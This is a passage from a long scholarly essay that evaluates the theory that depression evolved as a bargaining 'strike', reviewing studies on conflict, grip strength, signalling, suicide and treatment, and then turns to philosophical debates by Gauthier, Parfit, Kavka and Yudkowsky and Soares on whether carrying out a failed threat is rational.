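His papers don't all describe the hidden fact the same way. In 2002 he said it was how little the shared venture is currently worth to the depressed person, which she reveals by her willingness to put up with delay. In his later work with Syme, it is how much she needs help. But great need can make it harder to hold out. A worker with hungry children and no savings needs a pay rise more than anyone, and for that reason she can strike for only a few days. A widow in the same state may be the person least able to stop working. So a long withdrawal can show that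 someone's efforts bring her very little, but it is poor evidence of how desperate she is.

If Cramton and Tracy's version applies to families, the length of a depression instead indicates how much the partner can give. A husband with time and energy to spare would give way early, while one who was ill or exhausted would hold out because he had nothing more to give. His wife would stay depressed the longest and gain the least. Researchers could distinguish this version from Hagen's by measuring how much partners can give as well as how much the depressed person needs.

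The comparison with a full strike may also be too strong. In Cramton and Tracy's sample of 5,002 contract negotiations at large American workplaces between 1970 and 1989, workers went on strike in 10 percent of cases. In 47 percent they held out, staying at work under the expired contract while talks continued. They could put pressure on the firm by working to rule, doing exactly what the old contract required and nothing more.

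Depression often looks more like a work slowdown than a walkout. Hagen and Syme cite a study in which depressed American workers lost 5.6 productive hours a week, compared with 1.5 among workers in general, and 81 percent of the loss came from getting less done while at work. A partial withdrawal harms everyone less each week, so it should take longer to change anyone's mind. That might be one reason a typical depression lasts about six months, while half of the strikes in Cramton and Tracy's sample ended within 27 days.

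### A strike that nobody called

Depressed people don't decide to become depressed the way union members decide to strike. Strikers also announce what they want and go back to work when they get it, while many depressed people couldn't say what would help. In a 2006 discussion on Econlib, the economist Robin Hanson called this the most common objection to the theory. He answered that the social function of an action can be very different from anything the person is thinking.

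That is a fair reply to the complaint that depressed people don't feel as if they are bargaining, but a practical difficulty remains. A firm knows which wage would end a strike, but a husband has to guess whether his depressed wife wants more sleep, more money or a divorce. If he guesses wrong, his efforts change nothing, and he may reasonably conclude that her depression is unrelated to what he does.

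Strikes are also collective, because an employer can usually manage without one absent worker. A depressed person withdraws alone, so Hagen's model depends heavily on that person being hard to replace.

### Anger for some people, depression for others

The unified bargaining model combines this account with the idea that anger is a way of bargaining. An angry person threatens to harm the other side, which works best for people who are strong, have allies or, on Sell's evidence, are attractive. A depressed person can only stop providing benefits, which can work even for people who would lose any fight. In its simplest form, the model has four cases.

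| | Others rely on what the person does | Others can easily do without the person |
|---|---|---|
| Could win a fight, or has allies who could | Anger, with withdrawal in reserve | Anger |
| Would lose a fight | Depression | Neither works |

*Explaining the sex difference in depression* uses the model to try to explain why women are about twice as likely as men to suffer major depression. Across 112 sets of measurements, women's arms were on average 58 percent as strong as men's. The gaps in strength and depression both open in adolescence. If strength determines whether a person becomes angry or depressed, weaker people of either sex should be depressed more often, and much of the difference between men and women should disappear when researchers compare people of equal strength.

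The bottom right-hand case is a problem for any attempt to explain depression in general as a strike. An old man who lives alone, and on whom nobody depends, has nothing to withhold, so his depression can't succeed as a strike. Bargaining is only part of Hagen and Syme's account, which also includes psychological pain, so they could explain his low mood as a response to loss. They would find it harder to explain his complete loss of interest, because that is the symptom they use bargaining to explain.

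A union also chooses whom to strike against, but a depressed woman withdraws from her friends as well as from the husband who won't help. This seems wasteful if only he needs to change.

### When everyone has to agree

Depression would be a less wasteful strike if many people had to change at once. Paul Watson and Paul Andrews proposed this in 2002 as the social navigation hypothesis. On their account, people sometimes need a different role in life, but those around them benefit from the present one and hold them to it. Watson's *The Social Navigation / Niche Change Hypothesis of Depression* describes the resulting trap as having no single source.

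A man who wants to give up the family farm needs the consent of his wife, his parents, the brother who shares his machinery, the neighbour who rents his barn and the bank that holds his loan. Even if each of the six is 80 percent likely to agree and they decide independently, the chance that all agree is only about 26 percent. If he persuades them one at a time, the last can still block the plan. But if he becomes too depressed to get out of bed and milk the cows, all six are affected at once.

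They may not solve it. Each would prefer one of the others to make the sacrifice, so his parents may wait for his brother to take over the milking while his brother waits for them. A husband who is his wife's only source of help has no one else to leave the sacrifice to. The withdrawal also hurts the people who had already agreed.

Watson treats Hagen's model as closely related to his own rather than as a rival, but Watson's claims are broader. He regards mild and severe depression as degrees of a single adaptation that includes rumination, which he thinks helps the depressed person find a way out. He doesn't claim that every case of depression is useful.

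He also predicts that symptoms will worsen while there is still a chance of changing other people's minds, and ease once they have agreed or the chance has gone. Hagen and Syme report a robust association between depression and hopelessness, so the prediction can be right only if people often feel hopeless while those around them might still be persuaded.

### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a more basic doubt in 2004, in Marginal Revolution's *Evolutionary theories I don’t believe*. He could see why natural selection would make people sensitive to bad events, since this leads people to avoid them. He found it harder to see how being unhappy after the event could matter much.

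One reply is that people can still negotiate the consequences of an event after it is over. The widow's husband is dead, but her relatives haven't yet settled who will feed her children next year.

A more general reply is that a disposition to become depressed could help someone who never becomes depressed, just as a known readiness to reject low offers brings better offers in the ultimatum game. A husband who expects his wife to break down if he leaves everything to her may do his share of the nights with the baby from the start, so that the depression never happens.

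This works only if he expects it. In an American population study that Hagen and Syme cite, about half of the people who had ever had major depression had only one episode. Before that episode, their families had never seen them severely depressed, so they couldn't have learned from experience to prevent it. A milder low mood, or what had happened to other women in the village, might have warned them. Without any warning, the disposition to become depressed couldn't have influenced them beforehand, just as a hidden temper couldn't have influenced the nephew in the orchard. Any benefits that outweighed the harm of the depression would then have had to come after it began.

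## The evidence on the strike account of depression

If depression works as a strike, it should follow conflict as well as misfortune, and it should be more common among people who can't get their way by force. Other people should do more for someone once she becomes depressed, and her depression should lift when they do. Most rival theories also predict depression after misfortune, so evidence that it follows misfortune can't by itself favour Hagen's model over them.

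### Misfortune and conflict

Depression does usually follow misfortune. Hagen and Syme report that in many early studies about 80 percent of people with major depression had recently been through at least one adverse event, a much higher rate than among other people. In 1999, Kenneth Kendler and colleagues compared when stressful events and depression occurred in a large sample of American female twins. They concluded that the events were a substantial cause of depression, but that about a third of the link wasn't causal, because people prone to depression also tend to end up in high-risk situations.

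The evidence on conflict is harder to interpret. A two-year study of 1,869 English couples found that marital discord at the start predicted later depression, which fits the model. But depression at the start also predicted later discord, so some of the conflict around depressed people is a result of their depression.

Families often quarrel after a death, even though bereavement looks like misfortune without conflict. Of 156 Australian families that had lost a parent, about a third were in conflict six weeks later, a quarter at six months and 15 percent at 13 months. This fits Hagen's argument that a widow must ask her relatives for what her husband used to provide. Grief may also simply make people short-tempered.

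Anger is more of a problem for the model, because its unified version treats anger and depression as alternatives, yet depressed people tend to be angrier than others. Across 491 studies of employees, the average correlation among depression, anger, anxiety and negative feeling was 0.69.

One possible answer is that depressed people hold their anger in. In a 2004 study of 50 depressed patients, 82 percent said they suppressed anger, mostly to avoid losing social standing or damaging a relationship, and 88 percent felt trapped. The model predicts this for people who can't risk a fight. But among 536 American patients with major depression, those who openly showed irritability or anger had longer and more severe episodes. If open anger were the better tactic for those who can use it, their episodes should have been shorter and milder.

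### Physical strength

*Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* tested whether weaker people are more often depressed. It used data on 4,192 American adults aged 18 to 60 from a 2011–12 national health survey. They squeezed a device that measured their grip strength and answered nine questions about symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3. The study classed anyone with a total of 10 or more as depressed.

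Women's odds of being depressed were 1.66 times men's. Among people of equal grip strength, the difference between the sexes was no longer significant. An increase of two standard deviations in grip strength, roughly from weak to strong, went with 60 percent lower odds of depression. A stronger grip also went with less depression within each sex, which suggests that the link did not arise merely because most men have a stronger grip than most women.

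The researchers estimated that strength accounted for 63 percent of the sex difference in depression, with a margin of error from 10 to 150 percent. A figure above 100 percent would mean that men were more depressed than women of equal strength. *Strength is negatively associated with depression* repeated the analysis with the 2013–14 survey and estimated 39 percent, with a range from 5 to 77 percent.

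| Survey | Women's extra depression, in percentage points | Share that strength accounts for | That share in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 4.5 | 63% | 2.8 |
| 2013–14 | 6.4 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Both together | 5.5 | 48% | 2.6 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, and it hardly changes. The share fell mainly because the gap between the sexes was wider in the second survey. When the second study looked at symptoms separately, strength was most closely tied to loss of interest, low mood and suicidal thoughts, the symptoms that matter most to the bargaining model, and less closely to changes in appetite.

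Several of the predictions in the first study failed. The researchers expected strength to make more difference among men than among women, but it didn't. Stronger men reported fewer suicidal thoughts, as predicted, but stronger women reported more. When the researchers adjusted for differences in health, the link between strength and depression was no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for physical disability weakened the link most. Disability does make it harder to fight, as the researchers point out, but it can also bring pain and loss of income.

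Strength, age and sex together explained only 1.5 percent of the variation in depression scores. Depressed people are also less physically active, which could make them weaker. Neither survey measured conflict, anger or adversity, so nobody could check whether the weak, depressed participants had anyone to bargain with.

### Whether other people do more

Hagen (2002) gave questionnaires to 240 mothers and fathers with a new child. The more depressed one spouse was, the more the other reported increasing their investment in raising the child. As Hagen had predicted, fathers with more opportunities for other sexual relationships were more depressed, but mothers with more such opportunities were not. Econlib (2006) quotes a summary of another study, in which only a lot of help from the spouse and better interactions with the baby were associated with recovery from postpartum depression.

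These findings are consistent with the strike account, but they could have other explanations. A woman's husband would also have to do more of the childcare if she broke her arm, even though bones don't break in order to win help. Help may also speed a depressed mother's recovery because it lets her sleep.

In 1985, Biglan and colleagues watched couples discuss two of their marital problems for ten minutes each. In unhappy couples where the wife was depressed, the husband became less aggressive after she showed signs of depression, such as crying or looking down, and she showed fewer of these signs after he was kind to her. This looks like a small settlement. However, she also showed fewer signs after he was aggressive, and a strike wouldn't win much if the employer could end it with aggression.

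A 1987 experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers trained people to act depressed, anxious or normal in 15-minute conversations with female college students. The students thought worst of those who seemed depressed, but gave them more support and advice and less negative feedback. Sympathy or embarrassment could explain this, since the students had just met these people and didn't depend on them for anything.

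Over longer periods the results are mixed. Among 944 Canadians followed for 25 years, those who were more depressed at 19 had more social support a year later, but men who were more depressed at somewhat older ages had less support in later years.

If depression works like a strike, depressed people should also refuse bad terms. According to *From antidepressants and psychotherapy to oxytocin, vagus nerve stimulation, ketamine and psychedelics*, depressed patients reject more unfair offers in ultimatum games than healthy people do. But they also make fairer offers when proposing, which someone holding out for a bigger share has no obvious reason to do. A study of university students, *Subjective socioeconomic status moderates depression's impact on fairness perception*, found that depression affected rejections only indirectly, through how fair the offers seemed. Depressed people may therefore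 be more sensitive to unfairness, whoever it hurts.

### Whether people believe a depressed person

In *Depression and suicidality as evolved credible signals of need in social conflicts* (2022), Gaffney, Adams and colleagues tested the other half of the theory, that depression is a costly signal of need. They recruited 937 people in the United States and 303 in India to read short stories online.

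In one story, the reader has found a new partner after years alone. The reader's 13-year-old daughter, who has interfered with earlier relationships, says that this man has hit her, but she has no proof. Readers rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed her and how likely they were to do what she asked. Some then read that she had afterwards simply asked for help, and others that she had cried, become depressed or attempted suicide.

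Averaged over four such stories, depression raised readers' willingness to help by 16 points more than a plain request did. Crying had a smaller effect and a suicide attempt had a larger one. About three quarters of the effect of depression seems to have come from readers believing her more. Not all signs of mental illness had this effect. In a pilot study with 1,636 people, readers were much less inclined to believe or help a character with symptoms of schizophrenia.

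This is good evidence that depression can work as a signal, but it barely tests the strike account, because a strike has to move people who believe the trouble is real and are still reluctant to help. When American readers saw video evidence that the character had told the truth, their average willingness to help rose to 96 out of 100, which left hardly any reluctance for a strike to overcome. Real families may well be more reluctant, because these readers could promise help by moving a slider.

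The Indian participants read a different story, about a daughter whose parents can't afford the dowry for the man she loves. They barely reacted to her depression, or to later proof that she was right. Gaffney and colleagues suggest that most participants already believed her, that the researchers may have misunderstood how dowries work in India today, and that the Indian data were lower in quality. Any of these could be true, but an adaptation that all humans share ought to work in India too. Every character in need was also a young woman, so the experiment can't show whether people respond to depressed men the same way.

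More recent work outside the laboratory includes a 2025 exploratory study, listed by Washington State University, of how children signal need in Utila, Honduras. It covers crying, tantrums and sadness, so it is more relevant to signals of need in general than to major depression.

### Suicidal behaviour in the ethnographic record

Syme, Zachary Garfield and Hagen searched ethnographers' writings on 53 cultures for accounts of suicidal behaviour and what followed it. Their results describe what ethnographers happened to write down, and can't predict what would follow in a particular case.

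Of 84 accounts of suicide threats or attempts in which the person survived, 30 (36 percent) mentioned some later improvement, such as an end to abuse or to plans for an unwanted marriage. The psychologists C. A. Soper and Todd Shackelford criticised the theory and its supporters' use of this evidence. In *Response to: "Are depression and suicidality evolved signals? Evidently, no"*, Gaffney, Adams and colleagues (2023) found that 44 of the other 54 accounts did not mention what happened next. Excluding those 44 raises the share with an improvement to 75 percent.

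The higher figure is probably too high, because ethnographers have more reason to describe the aftermath when something changed. Both figures also leave out everyone who died. Among the Bimin-Kuskusmin of Papua New Guinea, an anthropologist recorded 18 deaths among men for each attempt that a man survived. A signal that nearly always kills the sender can't work as the theory requires. Gaffney and colleagues attribute this high ratio to the scorn that male survivors faced, and they agree that researchers need better data on how attempts compare with deaths in small societies.

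The original study itself counted evidence against the bargaining model, including private acts and cases where nothing changed. This answers the complaint that the model's supporters ignore cases that don't fit, but it also means the model doesn't explain all suicidal behaviour.

### Recovery and relapse

Depression often lifts after something in a person's life improves. In a 1995 study of patients with anxiety or depression, positive changes were twice as common as usual in the three months before recovery. A later analysis of the same data found that such changes nearly tripled the rate of recovery. But some patients recovered without a positive change, and others stayed depressed despite one.

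The bargaining model also requires that other people bring about the improvement, and that they do so because of the depression. In one study, 76 percent of the improvements were outside the depressed person's control, so family and friends could have caused them, but so could luck. One patient recovered after learning that a cancer diagnosis had been a mistake, which involved no concession from anyone. Hagen and Syme accept that, on present evidence, depression may have no effect on whether such improvements happen, or may even make them less likely.

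A study of divorce comes closer to testing the strike account. Rosenström and colleagues (2017) compared four explanations of why divorce and depression go together, using data on antidepressant use among 304,111 Finns, recorded every three months over ten years. The data best fitted a model in which the risk of divorce triggers depression, which then makes divorce less likely. This pattern would appear if the depressed person's spouse gave way, but also if the depressed person thought hard about how to save the marriage or became too discouraged to leave.

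Relapses and chronic depression are also difficult for the strike account to explain. About 12 to 15 percent of people who have ever had major depression have it chronically, and in a Dutch study 27 percent of those who had recovered became depressed again within 20 years. A strike could start again if the family went back to its old ways or a new dispute arose. It is harder to explain why a strike would continue for years without success, or after help has arrived. Hagen and Syme allow that some cases, such as those among psychiatric inpatients, may be real disorders.

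### Driving people away, and hiding it

Research since the 1970s has repeatedly found that depressed people put others off. Critics including Nesse and the psychologist Daniel Nettle have asked how depression could have evolved to get help from the people it alienates.

Hagen and Syme reply that depression is supposed to be unpleasant for others, just as anger is. Parents attend quickly to a screaming baby partly because they want the screaming to stop. Hagen and Syme acknowledge that crying can also lead parents to avoid or abuse a baby.

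This reply risks counting both help and rejection as evidence for the model. But the model predicts that people will abandon a depressed person who is easy to replace, such as a new acquaintance, and help one who isn't, such as a child or their baby's other parent. Comparing the two kinds of relationship would therefore be a fairer test than counting how often people help.

Many depressed people also hide how they feel, which seems odd if depression is a signal. Gaffney and colleagues answer the same objection about suicide with a meta-analysis of 36 studies, covering 14,601 people who died by suicide. In 44.5 percent of cases, the person had communicated an intention to die. They say this is probably an underestimate, but the studies found no such communication in more than half of the cases.

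Hiding depression weakens it less as a strike than as a signal, because a husband who doesn't know his wife is depressed still notices that she has stopped cooking and going to work.

### What the rival theories explain better

Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist, has proposed that low mood makes people give up goals they can't reach. For example, a woman who has spent five years trying to save a failing shop will stop losing money if she loses interest in it and gives it up. Nesse's account explains better than the strike account why people become depressed when nobody depends on them, and why depression so often comes with hopelessness. It explains less well why the woman would also lose interest in her friends, who have nothing to do with the shop.

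According to the social competition hypothesis, depression makes people submit after a defeat. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes this as a state of "entrapped defeat", which stops a futile struggle, saves energy and reduces the risk of further harm. The hypothesis fits the slumped posture and lowered eyes of many depressed people. It can also explain why the husbands in Biglan's study became less aggressive, since their wives may no longer have seemed to be challenging them. But it doesn't easily explain depression in a parent whose child has died of an infection, because the parent hasn't lost a contest with anyone.

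Paul Andrews and J. Anderson Thomson argue that depression keeps people's attention on a difficult problem until they solve it. This explains rumination, the repetitive thinking that depressed people find hard to stop, whereas a strike wouldn't require it. The evidence that rumination leads to solutions is weak. In a 2020 study, depressed inpatients analysed the causes of their problems more than other people did, but didn't spend more thought on solving them. Those who thought more about solutions had improved by the end of their stay, but the advantage had gone by the follow-up. Treatments that suppress rumination also seem to help, which they shouldn't if rumination helps people solve their problems.

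Mainstream psychiatry regards major depression as a disorder with no function. Some evolutionary accounts accept this but hold that a form of low mood is useful. *On the nature of grief* describes a young animal that, when separated from its mother, switches between searching for her and waiting quietly, depending on which is more likely to work. On this account, clinical depression is an inability to switch when circumstances change. Such accounts explain chronic depression more easily than the strike account does, along with the roughly one in five cases in which the early studies found no adverse event.

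Hagen and Syme challenge the disorder view by arguing that depressive symptoms vary continuously, with no gap between depressed people and everyone else. They also point out that new cases are common from adolescence onwards, whereas schizophrenia usually begins in youth and dementia in old age. These are reasonable doubts about where psychiatrists draw the line, but they don't show that severe depression is useful. Very high blood pressure is harmful, for example, even though blood pressure also varies continuously.

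| Account | When depression should be most likely | When it should lift |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Others rely on the person and could give more, but won't | They give more |
| Giving up a goal | The person keeps pursuing something out of reach | The person drops the goal, or it comes within reach |
| Submission | After losing to someone stronger | The conflict is over and the winner leaves the loser alone |
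| Rumination | The person faces a complex problem | The person solves it |
| Disorder | The person is vulnerable, with or without a cause | With time or treatment, whatever others concede |

More than one account could be true. Combining them, as Hagen and Syme do, makes a theory more plausible but harder to test.

### Evidence that would separate them

Nearly every theory in the table can explain why a depressed person gets better when their life improves, so researchers need to look at cases where the theories make different predictions.

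The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for people nobody relies on. If depression were mainly a strike, these people should have it less often. But living alone is a risk factor for depression. This is evidence against the model, though it doesn't refute it, because someone who lives alone may still have children or colleagues who depend on them.

A better study would begin before anyone was depressed. Researchers could ask pregnant women and their partners how much each relies on the other, how much more each could do, and what they disagree about. If some of the women later became depressed, the strike account predicts, as no rival account does, that the first partners to give in would be those who lost most from the depression and could most easily do more. Researchers could also test whether help ends depression by randomly offering extra leave to half the partners of depressed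 mothers. If those partners used the leave to do more at home but the mothers recovered no faster than the others, the result would count heavily against the strike account.

If these studies found a correlation between depression and help, it would show at most that depression brings help today. It wouldn't show that depression evolved for bargaining, because traits have many effects that played no part in their evolution. Supporters would also need evidence that people prone to depression left more descendants because of the help they won.

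This requirement is demanding because major depression can take away a person's interest in food, sex and their own children, and some depressed people die by suicide. Suppose, for illustration, that an episode reduces the number of surviving children someone can expect by 4 percent, and that a successful strike raises it by 10 percent. Selection would then favour the tendency only if more than 40 percent of episodes succeeded. None of the studies described here measured these quantities in societies like those in which humans evolved. Gaffney and colleagues agree that they haven't proved that depression and suicidal behaviour are adaptations, or that the benefits of self-harm outweighed its harms.

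### Whether to treat depression

Even if depression evolved as a strike, this wouldn't settle whether to treat it. Fever helps the body fight infection, but doctors still bring it down when it becomes dangerous. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, however much misery they cause, and a patient is entitled to care more about being less miserable than about having more descendants.

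Hagen and Syme also worry that if a woman is depressed because her employer exploits her, drugs that relieve her symptoms without changing her job could make it easier to keep exploiting her. That is a good reason to ask about her work and help her change it, but not to withhold treatment, because she may need to feel better before she can look for another job or stand up to her boss.

They also report that antidepressants improve symptoms by less than two points more than a placebo, on a scale from 0 to 52. Patients and doctors should want to know this, whether depression is an adaptation or a disorder. The figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether a drug is working for a particular patient, and a theory about evolution is not a reason for anyone to stop taking one.

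The model could still affect which treatments doctors try first. If a depression began with a conflict at home, couples therapy or practical help with a baby might do more than treating only the patient. Researchers can test this in trials without settling why depression evolved. Anyone who is suicidal needs help immediately, whichever theory is right.

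## Whether it is rational to act on anger once deterrence has failed

Whether to treat a depression depends on what would help the patient now, not on what depression evolved to do. Whether the same is true of anger is less clear, because philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether someone who had good reason to make a threat also has reason to carry it out.

Suppose a seller gains from any price above $10,000 and has made clear that she will walk out if a buyer offers less than $15,000. Nine buyers in ten believe her and pay $15,000. Over ten negotiations she gains $45,000, while a calm seller who accepts $11,000 each time gains $10,000. The tenth buyer now makes a final offer of $11,000. They will never meet again and nobody else will hear what she does, so walking out can't protect her reputation.

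Her temper has paid very well overall, but acting on it now would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a nuclear version of the problem in 1978. A country that wants as little harm as possible may prevent an attack by sincerely intending to strike back. If the attack comes anyway, striking back only kills more people.

### Gauthier's constrained maximization

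David Gauthier's 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* argues that self-interested people have reason to be moral. Gauthier's straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for her at each moment. His constrained maximizer keeps agreements that benefit everyone, even when she could gain by cheating, as long as she expects the others to keep them too. In Frank's prisoner's dilemma, she would cooperate with other honest people and defect against cheats.

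Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can often tell what they are disposed to do. Others then exclude straightforward maximizers from profitable agreements, so a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximizer. Gauthier then argues, though this step is disputed, that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when the act itself is a loss.

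Gauthier had already applied this reasoning to nuclear retaliation in 1984. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, explains that Gauthier thought it inconsistent to approve of intending to retaliate while condemning retaliation. On this view the seller should walk out, because her temper was worth having despite the risk of meeting a buyer like today's, and she could not have earned the $45,000 without being someone who would refuse him.

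Mark Vorobej objected that the seller should redo the calculation once her threat has failed. A disposition to refuse low offers was best for her this morning, but now that the buyer has made his final offer, she would do better with a disposition to accept. Gauthier could answer that nobody would fear her anger if she would drop it at this point. That is true, but MacIntosh calls it wishful thinking to conclude that she should hold on to it. Walking out doesn't become rational just because it would be useful to her if it were.

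### Parfit's robber and his coconut

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In his main example, taken from Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man opens it, the robber may kill them all to avoid being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad. The robber can now see that threats are useless and that the man is in no state to call the police, so the robber has little reason to stay.

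Taking the drug was rational. But while it lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts were rational too, because they convinced the robber that the drug had worked. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, therefore changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The mad acts then achieve nothing, but Gauthier would still have to call them rational because they come from a disposition that is good for the man to have.

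This powerful objection applies to the seller. Her refusal is much less strange than burning a manuscript, but it is a by-product in the same way. She earned the $45,000 because buyers believed she would refuse, and refusing today adds nothing to that sum.

In Parfit's other example, two people on a desert island can see each other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to set off the bomb unless the other man gives him a coconut.

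Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the man to die rather than hand over the coconut. He later said that a person should act on a disposition only if he still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit then supposed that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party had just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised rule still implies that the man should refuse to hand over the coconut and die, even though he would be rescued within minutes if he gave it up.

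Gauthier could narrow the rule again, so that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. That would save the man on the island and let the seller take her $1,000. But it would ruin his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but once the time comes to pay, it may do nothing but cost them money.

Parfit concludes that it may be rational for the seller to have a temper but irrational to act on it. Gauthier objected that, on this view, being rational could be a curse, as it is for the calm seller who earns $35,000 less. Parfit accepts this, but argues that a belief can be useful and still false. His example is a demon who rewards everyone who believes that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie.

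### The toxin puzzle

The seller might hope to avoid the problem by making up her mind in advance. Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) shows why this is difficult. Someone offers a woman $1 million if she intends tonight to drink a poison tomorrow that will make her sick for a while. Only tonight's intention matters, so she can keep the money without drinking.

By the time she has to drink the poison, she will either have earned the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She knows this tonight, so it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to drink it. The $1 million gives her an excellent reason to intend to drink, but people form intentions by considering reasons for the act, and she has no reason to drink.

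Likewise, the prospect of better offers gives the seller a reason to intend to refuse $11,000, but no reason to actually refuse it. A purely calculating seller can't sincerely intend to walk out, even if she says she will.

She could still arrange things so that she will have to walk out. MacIntosh notes that a person who can't intend to retaliate can still press a button that starts a retaliating machine, because pressing the button is worthwhile in itself. Schelling's $5,000 bet works this way, and anger may too, since people don't usually become angry by deciding that anger would be useful. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) criticizes Gauthier for never specifying how people could bind their future choices, and emotions are an obvious way they might.

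But if anger works like a machine in the seller's head, it's doubtful that she chooses to walk out at all. MacIntosh compares a man who puts slow poison in someone's soup and then regrets it. There is no antidote, so he sits by the bed and apologises. He killed his victim freely, but he made that choice before the meal. If rage made the seller leave in the same way, leaving would be like sneezing, and it would make no sense to ask whether it was rational.

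Real anger usually leaves people more control than this. In the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, most second players held back from revenge when it was expensive. The seller can probably hold back too, so she still has a decision to make.

### Binmore's criticism and the dispute over Frank

The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in 1994 that Gauthier's argument works only if other people can see what someone is disposed to do and she can't do anything else when the time comes. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma assumes neither. If the players could visibly bind themselves beforehand, they would be playing a different game, with an extra move at the start, and they could cooperate in it without any new theory of rationality. In the ordinary game, each player still does better by cheating.

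The same reasoning applies to the sale. If the seller can still choose after hearing the offer, $1,000 is better than nothing, but she has no choice to make if her refusal is already fixed.

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, used Binmore's criticism against Frank. They argued that Frank's theory is a version of constrained maximization, and that games which allow constrained maximization are mathematically incoherent.

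That seems too harsh on the commitment theory in general. The indirect evolutionary models are consistent, because nobody in them chooses a disposition or acts against their own preferences.

Ross and Dumouchel still agreed with Frank that emotions have a strategic use. They described emotions as social signals that follow a culture's conventions and help people settle which game they are playing, and they rejected the common picture of emotions as inner states.

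Suppose two neighbours can mend a shared wall. Each gains 4 if both turn up, but one who turns up alone gains nothing. A neighbour who stays at home gains 2 whatever the other does. Economists call this an assurance game because each wants to help if sure that the other will. A warm greeting the evening before may be enough to reassure them, since neither gains by misleading the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a cheat would gain by giving the same greeting. Ross and Dumouchel therefore allow that emotions can work as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

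Haggling is harder to fit into this account. The conference paper *Emotions, Signalling and Strategic Coordination* suggests that emotional signals are especially useful in bargaining for conveying how strongly people want something. On that view, the buyer could have learned from the seller's anger how much she minded a low price. But a seller who hardly minded would gain by looking just as angry, so a shared convention doesn't prevent faking. The signal also gives the seller no reason to walk out once the buyer has ignored it.

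Frank replied in the same issue of the journal, defending the claim that people can detect sincerity. Ross and Dumouchel answered him in *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (2004). Frank's defence rests partly on modest evidence. The people in his experiment with Gilovich and Regan did little better than they would have by predicting cooperation every time.

Even if people could detect sincerity perfectly, that would answer only Binmore's objection about transparency. The seller may be sincere when she says she'll walk out and still take the money an hour later.

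### When anger changes what the seller wants

The argument so far has assumed that the seller cares only about money. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier and his critics went wrong by holding people's preferences fixed. If a country could prevent an attack by coming to prefer retaliation, he argues, its original wish to minimize harm would give it reason to acquire that preference. If the country were attacked anyway, it would retaliate because that was now what it most wanted.

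Anger could change the seller's preferences without her having to plan it. At a price of $11,000, the buyer gains $9,000. If each dollar he gains bothers her as much as losing 12 cents of her own, accepting is worth $1,000 − $1,080, or −$80, to her. Walking out is worth $0, so she prefers it. The original dilemma counted only her money, so it no longer describes her choice. If she knows beforehand that a low offer will make her this angry, she can also sincerely intend to refuse it, which avoids the toxin puzzle.

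Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis had already objected that a new desire to retaliate may not outweigh everything else a person wants. If each dollar the buyer gains bothers the seller only as much as losing 10 cents, accepting is still worth $100 to her, so she should take the money even though she resents him. MacIntosh replies that a person must revise all her preferences together, so that after an attack she wants retaliation more than anything else, but few angry people are that single-minded.

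MacIntosh thinks it can also be rational to pursue a goal by ceasing to want it. He imagines someone who will give you a thing you badly want, but only if you come to want just as badly not to have it. Making the change is rational, he thinks, if you wanted to have the thing, rather than to enjoy having it. Similarly, people make wills because they want their families to inherit, even though they won't be there to see it.

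Under this answer, the seller's refusal is rational only in the sense that it serves what she wants now. The madman who wants a nuclear war is rational in the same sense if he presses the button.

### Choosing a policy without anger

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory under which a seller could refuse the offer without being angry. The paper contrasts it with causal decision theory, in which a person picks the act with the best effects. Once the buyer has offered $11,000, that act is plainly to accept.

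A person using functional decision theory instead asks which result of her way of deciding would be best, counting everywhere that result makes a difference. This may include the mind of someone predicting her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the person to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other.

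In another of Parfit's examples, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to town if he agrees to pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. If he follows causal decision theory, he will see no point in paying once he is safe. The driver realises this and leaves him behind. A hitchhiker who follows functional decision theory pays in town, because people whose reasoning leads them not to pay are very likely to be left in the desert.

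In one thought experiment, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1 million each, unless he pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that he will pay, so being willing to pay makes him a good target. If she predicts perfectly, she will never threaten someone who would refuse.

Suppose a blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 9 in every 10,000 people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs a victim $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs him $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that he should refuse, even after he has received the threat and knows that refusing will cost him $1 million. If the blackmailer made this mistake with more than 1 in 1,000 such people, the victim should pay.

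This is very close to dying over the coconut, a conclusion that Gauthier eventually gave up. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by arguing that people should do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. Parfit would say that this again confuses a useful policy with a rational act. But their theory avoids the stranger conclusion in his robbery example, that the man should burn his manuscripts. The robber was reacting to the drug, not predicting whether the man would burn them, so on their theory the man has no reason to do so.

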